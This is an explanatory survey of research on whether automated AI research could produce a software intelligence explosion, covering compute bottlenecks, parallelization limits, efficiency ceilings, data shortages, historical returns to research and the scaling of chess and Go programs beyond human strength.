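Whitfill and Wu (2025) make the most direct attempt to measure ρ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The elasticity is above 1 if the two are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements, in which case research has a cap.

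The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company increases its compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. To estimate it, Whitfill and Wu compared compute per employee with relative prices, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

When they measured experiments by raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 and no cap. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

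The versions disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. The companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. They would do this as compute got cheaper if it could replace labour, but they would also do it as near-frontier experiments got more expensive if researchers were of little use without them.

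Neither estimate deserves much weight. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Research compute is the weakest variable. Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure from the research group Epoch AI, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The method uses only changes, so a wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if it was constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

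Whitfill and Wu also point out a problem with the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding training run size to the analysis should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate collapsed.

The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude from the limited data that AI can't set off an intelligence explosion through software alone if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow. They don't know whether that condition holds. Experiments that use little compute may not show much about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and they might learn to do it better.

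### Getting more from each experiment

Tom Davidson answers the compute bottleneck objection by arguing that better researchers can get more from each experiment. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Thomas Houlden, cites an analysis from the AI 2027 forecasting project of how abundant AI labour could do this. AI researchers could run smaller experiments, choose and design them more carefully, and waste less compute. Whitfill and Wu can't test this idea with their data because they treat all labour as equal in quality.

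Their model can account for this, though. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu hold this advantage fixed because they assume AI is no better than people at extrapolating from small experiments. If AI increased the advantage tenfold, the cap in the example would rise from 32 to 320, but how much AI could increase it is unknown.

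Forethought also cites interviews in which AI researchers told the AI 2027 team that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. This suggests that compute matters less than the equal weights above imply. But it barely constrains the cap, which depends on a far more extreme change than the modest one the researchers described. Assuming research input falls by the same 40%, their answer is consistent with a cap of about 13 if ρ is −1 and nearly 5,000 if ρ is −0.2.

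A thought experiment that Forethought uses has a similar weakness. The argument is that if progress would be far slower with 30 times fewer researchers at the leading laboratories, each thinking 30 times more slowly, then 900 times more labour might make it far faster. But a severe slowdown is also what we would expect if the bottleneck were real. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, cutting labour 900-fold slows research by a factor of nearly 90, while raising it 900-fold speeds research up by a factor of only 10.

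Better algorithms might also ease the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, an experiment that reaches a given level of capability needs half the compute. The same chips then supply twice the AI labour and twice as many experiments, so research input doubles whatever the value of ρ, and *r* above 1 is again enough for acceleration. This works if experiments at the old level of capability stay informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the newest one, better algorithms don't let them run more experiments, because the capability of the newest model and the capability reached in experiments rise in the same proportion.

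The previous section described a cap set by tasks that only people can do. That cap rises as AI learns more of these tasks, whereas software alone doesn't add chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues call this indirect evidence, because nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

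### Limits on parallel work

Even with plenty of chips, a laboratory might be unable to use all its AI researchers at once. The parameter λ in the Jones law accounts for some of this, but under that law, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. With λ at 0.6, the gain is 52% whether a laboratory goes from 100 researchers to 200 or from a billion to two billion.

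The economist Phil Trammell thinks this is implausible. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers work on it, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

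Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever helps people or AIs divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on the same project. The scarcer input limits the pace of research, so adding researchers doesn't help if this technology lags behind. A laboratory can use only a limited number of researchers productively at any given time, but that limit can rise.

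What happens after full automation depends on how fast it rises. Take the earlier example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, where each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers:

- If the maximum also at least doubles each time, it never constrains research, and the growth rate rises by 15% with each doubling.
- If the maximum rises by 75% each time and is already the constraint, the growth rate rises by 6%. Progress still explodes, but later.
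- If the maximum rises by 59%, growth is merely exponential, and if it rises by less, growth slows down.

In Trammell's model, an *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one, because the estimate comes from a period when laboratories could have used more researchers than they had. AI could add a very large number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems, the chips of a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ.

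Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't be perfectly parallel. First, some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and adding chips allows more experiments at once but doesn't shorten any of them. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and fit those results together.

AI should be better than people at this coordination. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, reducing the need for deep hierarchies. Trammell accepts that switching from human to AI researchers could greatly increase how many can work together, but this would be a one-time increase of finite size.

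Copies of one model also tend to share biases. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones. Trammell still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, but thinks its timing is much less certain than standard models imply.

Hardly anyone has measured how quickly the maximum rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far they get in a fixed time. This could show the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools increase it.

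Training runs are the most important sequential step, and they can take three months or more. They contribute to the minimum generation time that Ord expects. Chan and colleagues describe two ways around this delay. A company can keep improving the same model after its initial training, or use more efficient algorithms to finish training sooner. With the second option, a company that doubles its efficiency can train an equally capable model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

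### How far software can improve

Algorithmic efficiency must stop rising at some point, since learning anything takes some computation. Forethought puts the effective limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first AI that fully automates AI research. At the recent pace of about a tenfold rise in effective compute per year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

To get this range, Forethought assumes that developers train the first such AI with 10^28 operations, and estimates that efficiency could improve about 10,000-fold before AI learned as efficiently as people do. It then adds the gains that might be possible beyond human learning, for instance from better data and learning algorithms. Forethought acknowledges that much of this second step is guesswork.

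Acceleration would probably end well before efficiency reached its limit. Forethought assumes that *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. If so, and *r* starts at *r*₀, it drops below 1 and acceleration ends after a fraction 1 − 1/*r*₀ of the doublings.

| Starting *r* | Gain before acceleration ends, limit 6 orders of magnitude away | Gain before acceleration ends, limit 16 orders of magnitude away |
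| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 10-fold | 460-fold |
| 1.5 | 100-fold | 220,000-fold |
| 3 | 10,000-fold | 46 billion-fold |

Forethought's median estimate for the starting value of *r*, adjusted for compute bottlenecks, is 1.2. At that value, acceleration ends a sixth of the way to the limit, measured in doublings, and efficiency then keeps rising at a slowing pace. This assumes that *r* falls steadily. If *r* stayed level until AI was close to the limit, acceleration would last almost all the way. Sceptics cited by Forethought, such as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, doubt that a software explosion could last for more than one order of magnitude, which is about the same as the table's result under its least favourable assumptions.

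Some components have much nearer limits, such as the program in the previous section that can be made at most twice as fast. Other improvements work only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Hardware can also limit software progress, because as models grow, chips may spend most of their time moving data between memory and processors or between chips rather than calculating.

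A limit on one component doesn't stop progress if researchers can improve or replace the others. Genewein and colleagues attribute the efficiency gains of the past decade mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. This gives some support to extrapolating the trend, though it isn't evidence of how many small changes are left.

### Data and feedback

Developers are using up the human writing that language models learn from. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028.

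How much this matters depends on where algorithmic progress comes from, which researchers disagree about. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge which argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They also cite a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, in which most algorithmic progress makes the available data go further. If Millidge is right, even a laboratory full of excellent AI researchers could run out of data, whereas if Ho and colleagues are right, better algorithms would themselves relieve the shortage.

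AI can also generate data. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and may get worse, but Genewein and colleagues expect better results if a model spends extra compute on improving its answers before its successor learns from them. Simulations are another source. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a huge set of automatically generated tasks, and a laboratory with more compute could generate more. Genewein and colleagues conclude that, with these sources, a shortage of data would slow progress but not stop it.

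This works best where a program can check the results. AI research is a fairly good case, since AI agents can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. In biology, as Chan and colleagues note, feedback may have to come from real experiments that are slower, noisier and more expensive. A data shortage could therefore hold AI back in many of the fields people care about while leaving the feedback loop within AI research intact.

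Genewein and colleagues regard evaluation as one of the most plausible barriers to recursive self-improvement. AI that improves quickly needs tests that get harder just as quickly. People can't write such tests fast enough even now, and nobody knows how to build a finite test of general ability above the human level. AI could write the tests instead, for instance by having one system set problems for another. Developers could also reward progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, but feedback would be rare and slow.

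### Slower growth of compute

Ten more years of growth at the recent rate would multiply spending on AI hardware by about 9,500. No economy could afford this unless AI made the economy itself grow enormously. Local opposition is also an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

If spending stayed level while chips and algorithms kept improving at their recent rates, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of roughly tenfold, and a tenfold gain would take about 18 months instead of 12. If computing power stopped growing, the same gain would take about 25 months. The 18- and 25-month estimates are probably too short, because algorithmic progress needs chips for experiments and some algorithmic gains appear only in larger models.

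A slowdown in compute matters most if *r* is below 1, because progress then depends on growing inputs from outside. If *r* is well above 1 and no bottleneck intervenes, software progress could keep accelerating on existing chips. A chip shortage would then be more likely to delay the acceleration than prevent it, because it would postpone the AI systems that could start it.

### Routes around the limits

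Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more scaling, a new technical paradigm, large groups of cooperating AIs, and recursive self-improvement. These routes could run in parallel, and a limit that blocks one may leave another open.

Shortages of data, energy and money limit scaling most. A new paradigm might need far less of all three, but nobody can forecast when researchers will find one. A new paradigm could also change the limits themselves, since Forethought's range assumes that the current one continues. Groups of AIs could outperform human organisations even if no single system rose much above top-human level. This might get them past the "abstraction barrier", the possible inability of AI to form concepts that people don't already have.

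The groups would still have to test new ideas about the physical world at the speed of chemical reactions, machinery and living things. If superintelligence requires these tests, Genewein and colleagues think intelligence might grow only as fast as experimental science, however quickly AI can think.

Governments or companies could also deliberately slow AI development, whichever route it took. Genewein and colleagues think that a serious accident could make further scaling politically or commercially impossible while it was still technically feasible. But they expect military and economic competition to create pressure against slowing down, and they consider effective international agreement hard to reach and perhaps unrealistic.

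## Estimates from the history of research productivity

Economists estimate *r*, the returns to research, by comparing how fast a technology improved in the past with how fast research on it grew. Nobody can yet measure *r* for AI systems that do all the research themselves, so these historical estimates serve as a substitute.

### Why steady growth needed more researchers

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues divided the growth rate of each technology by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. It fell in almost every case they studied. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, at a similar rate for treatments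 of cancer and heart disease, and by about 10% a year in the average firm.

Across the US economy, total factor productivity, the output produced from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15% a year. By 2014, the country was doing roughly 30 times as much research as in 1948, but productivity was growing no faster. Under the Jones law, the rising difficulty of research would have slowed productivity growth if research input had stayed constant. Dividing productivity growth by research growth gives an *r* of 0.27, which means research input has to grow by 3.7% for every 1% rise in productivity.

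*r* can be above 1 even when research productivity is falling. Transistor counts grew by roughly 35% a year, doubling about every two years, while the research behind them grew by about 7% a year. That puts *r* at around 5, even though chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson cite similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips that run AI, but warn that both may be too high. Under the Jones law, chips that could do all their own research would have improved faster and faster. An economy with an *r* of 0.27 would need other feedback loops, such as investment, for its growth to accelerate.

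Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data for the US economy and got an *r* of about 0.25, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues had reported. They also found that the data barely show that research affects productivity. Research and productivity both rose so steadily that 66 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. A model in which research had no effect fitted the data almost as well. Most people have other reasons to think that research affects productivity, but the estimate of *r* depends on assuming that it does.

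### Epoch AI's estimates for software

Software research is more like AI research than crop or drug research is. Erdil and colleagues, then at Epoch AI, found their best data in computer chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform and publish the results. Erdil and colleagues measured algorithmic efficiency by calculating how much extra compute each gain in playing strength was worth. For research input, they used the number of tests completed each day. They then estimated the values of λ and β that made Stockfish's history from 2013 to 2024 most likely, allowing for random variation and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when developers added a small neural network.

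The estimate of *r* was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so *r* is probably below 1, though the data don't rule out a value above 1. This time there was decent statistical evidence that research input mattered.

Dividing Stockfish's annual efficiency growth of 55% by its annual testing growth of 23% would have given a very different answer, an *r* of 2.4. This shortcut is accurate if both have settled into steady growth. The fitted model implies that they had not, because in it 23% annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency. The shortcut therefore overestimates returns by treating a period of unusually quick gains as typical. Several of the estimates for AI below depend on the same shortcut.

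For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They began with a range of possible values for *r*, from about 0.03 to 37, and narrowed it using that rate and the growth in the number of authors publishing on the subject. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill added an estimate for language models, which Tadepalli lists alongside the others.

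| Field | Efficiency doubles about every | Central estimate of *r* | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 15 months | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming | 6 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (Atari games) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Language models | 8 months | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
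| Logic (SAT) solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The intervals cover 90% of the probability, except the one for chess, which covers 95%. All the central estimates except the one for chess are above 1, but only the intervals for language models and SAT solvers (programs that search for inputs that make a logical formula true) are entirely above 1. The estimate for SAT solvers is the least secure. It uses a doubling time of two years, the usual figure for hardware, because of a paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

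With only one observation per field, nobody can check whether the Jones law fits the data. The results also depend on the starting assumptions, including how fast progress would normally be. Ho and Whitfill's own estimate for computer vision was 1.26, a little lower than the earlier one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives chess more weight than the other fields because its data are much better. That seems statistically right, but chess is less closely related to AI research than language models are.

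The fields also differ in what "efficiency" means. The vision figure measures the compute needed to train a system, and the Atari figure measures how much experience a system needs to learn a game. Neither directly measures how many more AI researchers a laboratory could run on the same chips.

### Eth and Davidson's range

Eth and Davidson started from the computer vision estimate of about 1.4 and used the other fields as checks. They also roughly estimated that *r* is about 4 for algorithms in general, because the median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. They say this figure should be treated with a lot of skepticism.

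Eth and Davidson then considered gains that the vision estimate leaves out. It covers training algorithms, but developers also improve models after the main training run and write software that helps the models use tools or break up a task. These gains multiply the gains from better training and might raise *r* by a factor of up to 2. New abilities might raise it by another factor of 2, because the compute saved on old tasks doesn't capture the value of doing new ones. Applying both corrections in full would raise the estimate of *r* from 1.4 to 5.6, but Eth and Davidson settled on a range of about 1 to 4.

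All the historical data come from periods when computing power was growing quickly, which is a reason to lower the estimate. More compute let researchers run more and larger experiments, and find algorithms that work well only on large computers. Researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale, and those would run out if the stock of chips stopped growing. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their range to about 0.5 to 2 for the case of fixed hardware. The low end applies if progress needs large experiments, and the high end if methods that need little compute, such as better prompting, can improve AI a great deal.

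This last correction matters most because it shifts the range from entirely at or above the threshold of 1 to about as far below 1 as above it, in proportional terms. Like the two upward corrections, it is a judgment rather than a measurement. Eth and Davidson conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is "at least decently likely" but that nobody can be confident either way.

They expect *r* to fall as software approaches its limits, so they think *r* would start higher if AI automates research early than if it does so after people have found many more of the improvements.

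### How fast AI algorithms are improving

Estimating *r* for AI requires a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, and published rates vary widely. Analysts either measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given test score falls across successive models, or fit a statistical model to scores, compute and release dates. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that efficiency in pretraining grows by a factor of 3 per year, which became the standard figure. After an update to the data, the 95% interval for this estimate runs from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 64 per year.

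In February 2026, Ho collected later estimates for Epoch AI, with central values between 3 and 20 times a year. Ho's best guess was 10 times a year for all of training, including the stages after pretraining, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Cunningham and colleagues cite a lower estimate of 3.5 times a year for the whole training process. Tadepalli's main source suggests that the compute needed to *run* a model falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates for training to get 2.5.

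Small samples cause much of the disagreement. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating naively from this pair gives an efficiency gain of 240 million times a year. Another problem is that one of Ho's statistical models assumed all companies have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argued that without this assumption, the true rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

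Ho still thinks that severalfold gains each year are likely, because quite different methods suggest them. A simple comparison supports this. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same amount of compute to train. If other GPT models are used to estimate how much extra compute raises scores, the difference implies a twofold to fivefold gain each year.

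In the table, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubled divided by the number of times research input doubled. For the same growth in research input, faster efficiency growth therefore implies a higher *r*. A tenfold increase in efficiency each year is 3.32 doublings, compared with 1.58 for a tripling, so it gives an *r* 2.1 times as large.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* if research input grows 2.4 times a year | *r* if research input grows 3 times a year |
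| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 times | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 6 times | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 50 times | 4.5 | 3.6 |

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input both triple each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. Tadepalli uses growth of about 2.4 times a year in staff and 2.5 times a year in efficiency, and estimates *r* at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If Ho's rate is right, *r* is above 2 on either measure of research.

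Tadepalli also ran simulations to find out which unknown most affects whether acceleration sustains itself. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Combining the newest growth rate for efficiency with an old one for research would be a mistake, though. Ho isn't sure that efficiency was already growing tenfold a year before companies began to invest heavily in post-training, and research input may have sped up too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI was already adding a lot to research effort, some of the faster progress came from more research, and *r*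 has risen by less than the table suggests.

### What counts as research

Research input is at least as hard to measure as progress. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they couldn't decide whose work to count. Cheaper light came from better electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and much of the research behind them had other purposes.

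Research input is also hard to measure in AI. Staff at the leading companies has doubled about every 10 months, but those companies also use ideas from universities, chip makers and other branches of computer science. Suppose efficiency doubles every 8 months. If research input includes only company staff, *r* is 1.25. If the relevant research community is much larger and doubles every 20 months, *r* is 2.5. Counting published authors isn't much better, since a student publishing a first paper counts as much as a leading scientist.

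Companies also hire more researchers when a field looks promising, so growth in research could partly result from progress that was coming anyway. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this in the chess data and didn't find one. They note that this bias could make the estimate too high or too low.

### Rising compute and better data

The number of researchers and the amount of computing power have grown together throughout the history of modern AI, so their effects are hard to separate in the data. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of *r* may credit research with gains that came from rising compute or depended on it. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the efficiency gained since the older designs came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from better balancing model size and training data. Both changes help more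 at larger scale, so a laboratory that only bought more chips could appear to be finding better algorithms.

This could lower the estimates a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Suppose compute accounts for the other two-thirds of research input, and more labour always helps a little. If compute stopped growing, only a third of research input would respond to extra AI labour, and the estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63. The estimate would fall less if better algorithms also reduced the compute needed for experiments, as described in the previous section.

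Of the two corrections, the faster growth rate makes a self-sustaining acceleration more likely, while the dependence on compute makes it less likely. After weighing both, Ho considers the acceleration less likely than before, but doesn't think the compute bottleneck is strong enough to rule it out.

Some apparent algorithmic progress may also come from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. A tenfold gain each year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not very different. Ho suspects that better training data explains much of the gap. Developers now filter their data heavily, pay experts to write examples and train models on the output of other models. An early case was DistilBERT, a small model that learned by imitating the larger BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability while using 3% of the training compute. That 3%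 excludes the compute used to train BERT, and a company can't use this method to advance the frontier, because there is no better model to imitate.

Counts of researchers also exclude the billions of dollars that AI companies spend on data. If that spending has grown faster than their staff, total research input has grown faster than the researcher counts used in the estimates, and the true *r* is lower than estimated.

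### From human researchers to AI

Even a perfect estimate of *r* for the past might not hold for AI researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested models like the Jones law on economies growing by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, growth would be many times faster and research effort would rise by orders of magnitude in a short time, and nobody has observed how returns behave under those conditions.

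Eth and Davidson cite a study of many families of algorithms over several decades, which found very uneven progress. On large problems, close to half of the families had barely improved, about a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. The fields with estimates of *r* are those where progress was fast enough to measure. AI research is one of them today, but its progress could become as slow as in the stagnant families once the best methods are close to optimal.

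AI systems that are better at research than humans might find improvements that people would have missed, or people might already have made most of the easy ones.

Stockfish is the only system in the table above that was far stronger than any person throughout the period studied. Its efficiency still grew by 55% a year, so in chess at least, there was plenty of room to improve beyond top-human level. But the fitted *r* was below 1, and human researchers made the improvements, since Stockfish can't improve its own code.

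## Games in which machines passed the best players

Chess programs have been stronger than every human player for about twenty years, and Go programs for about ten. Developers have kept improving them, so board games offer the longest record of how much programs improve with more computing power and better algorithms after passing the best humans.

### The Elo scale

Most people who test game programs rate them on the Elo scale, which comes from human chess. The difference between two ratings predicts the score of a match, where a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, that player can expect

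score per game = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, scored 0.64 against the chess engine Stockfish in 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

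Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so ratings from lists with different opponents are hard to compare. The scale is also logarithmic in the odds of winning. If every doubling of compute adds 100 points, it also multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8 (assuming no draws). Returns then diminish steeply when measured in points, because each point takes more compute than the one before, but the odds rise almost in proportion to compute.

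### Chess: hardware, software and draws

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs on standard hardware since the 1980s. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the top program in 1984 was rated 1,631, and by 2005 a program on an ordinary home computer had passed the best human players, who are rated about 2,800 to 2,900. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a different list, on which Stockfish was rated 3,652 in April 2026.

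In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller measured how much extra thinking time helps a chess engine by having Komodo 9.3 play copies of itself that had half as much time. Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics* gives the results of 3,000 games at each setting. The last column is calculated from those results.

| Seconds per game for each side | Elo gain from doubling | Share of games drawn | Share of the other games won by the side with more time |
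| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 against 10 | 144 | 49% | 89% |
| 80 against 40 | 112 | 58% | 87% |
| 320 against 160 | 93 | 65% | 88% |
| 1,280 against 640 | 59 | 73% | 81% |
| 2,560 against 1,280 | 51 | 77% | 81% |

The Elo gain fell by almost two-thirds, but much of that drop came from draws. The side with more time still won 81% of the decisive games. The draws are more than a quirk of measurement, because chess is probably a draw with perfect play, and programs that make fewer mistakes give their opponents fewer chances to win. Kai Laskos, who had run a similar test with another engine, extrapolated from the Komodo results in the forum thread *Doubling of time control* and guessed that at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, every game would be a draw and extra time would gain nothing.

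Today's engines are close to that point. Blass estimates in another thread, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, that doubling the speed used to be worth something like 70 points and now gives top engines almost none. The Stockfish project's guide puts the draw rate between top engines at nearly 100% from balanced openings. In its example, an engine wins a match convincingly with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, but its lead is only 60 points. Testers therefore often start games from positions that favour one side, which produces more decisive games and widens the rating gaps. A flat rating curve in chess can mean that engines have stopped improving, or that the test can no longer detect the improvement.

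*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) ran the chess engine Stockfish 8, from 2016, at the speeds of older computers. Stockfish 8 would have had an Elo rating of about 3,000 on a home computer from 1997, when IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. At its largest, the gap between modern software and software of the time was equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. Hardware contributed more over a similar period, since a home processor from 2021 examines over 10,000 times as many positions per second as one from 1995.

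The benefit of better software depends on how much computing power it has. In the Computer Chess Index (2026) ratings, Stockfish gained 470 points between February 2018 and January 2026 in fast games, 338 in longer ones and 268 in the longest. An engine with plenty of time was already close to the ceiling, so better code improved it less. The advantage of modern software also shrinks on very slow machines, because no algorithm can do much with so few calculations. Better software seems to have helped most between these extremes.

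### Go and the value of search

Go leaves far more room than chess for programs to improve beyond the best human players, and its games almost never end in a draw. DeepMind's Go programs gained about 2,000 Elo points in roughly two years.

| Program | Elo rating | Hardware during play | Notable result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 graphics chips | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs (Google's AI chips) | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
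| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | 60–0 against professionals |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of training | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, 34 hours of training | about 4,430 | 4 TPUs | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero after 3 days |

The later programs used fewer chips during play, so their gains came from better algorithms and training. AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, has a lower rating because it trained for much less time. It passed AlphaGo Lee after only 8 hours of training, though on more than 5,000 TPUs.

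These programs combine a neural network, which suggests moves and judges positions, with a search that tries out lines of play before each move. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) notes that AlphaGo Zero was about 2,000 points stronger with search than when it played its network's preferred move, which is roughly the gap between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced AlphaZero's successor MuZero, found that longer searches in Go kept their advantage throughout training, even as the network improved.

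KataGo, an open-source Go program, rises from professional to superhuman strength as it searches more before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that KataGo without search played like a weak professional, with a rating of 2,738. With eight search steps per move, its rating was 3,063, among the top 500 players in the world. It became superhuman beyond 128 steps, and with 512 its rating was 4,500, over 600 points above the best person. From 8 steps to 512, each doubling added about 240 points. These estimates come largely from games between versions of KataGo, and they assume that an advantage over one opponent carries over to others. This assumption can fail, because some superhuman Go programs still had weaknesses that amateurs could exploit.

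In chess, the gain from search shrinks sooner. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style program for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost about $43 to rent. Its rating was 1,658 without search and 2,456 with 100 search steps per move. Three further tenfold increases in search steps added 469, 189 and 137 points, for a final rating of 3,251.

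Braun also trained a network about a thirteenth of the size to imitate the full one. With 100,000 search steps, the small network reached 2,873, slightly less than the full network reached with 1,000 steps. More search could make up for a weaker network, but it took roughly 100 times as many steps.

### Hex and other small games

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained hundreds of programs from scratch to map the whole curve of playing strength against compute for Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Doing the same for chess or Go would be too expensive for a researcher. Hex has simple rules and works on boards of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the problem as well as the compute.

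Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had the snapshots play about 700 million games. An existing program that plays perfectly on these boards provided a fixed reference point.

On every board, the best rating achievable with a given amount of training compute was flat near random play, then climbed by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and flattened again at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by 7. The curves for small boards predicted those for larger ones well.

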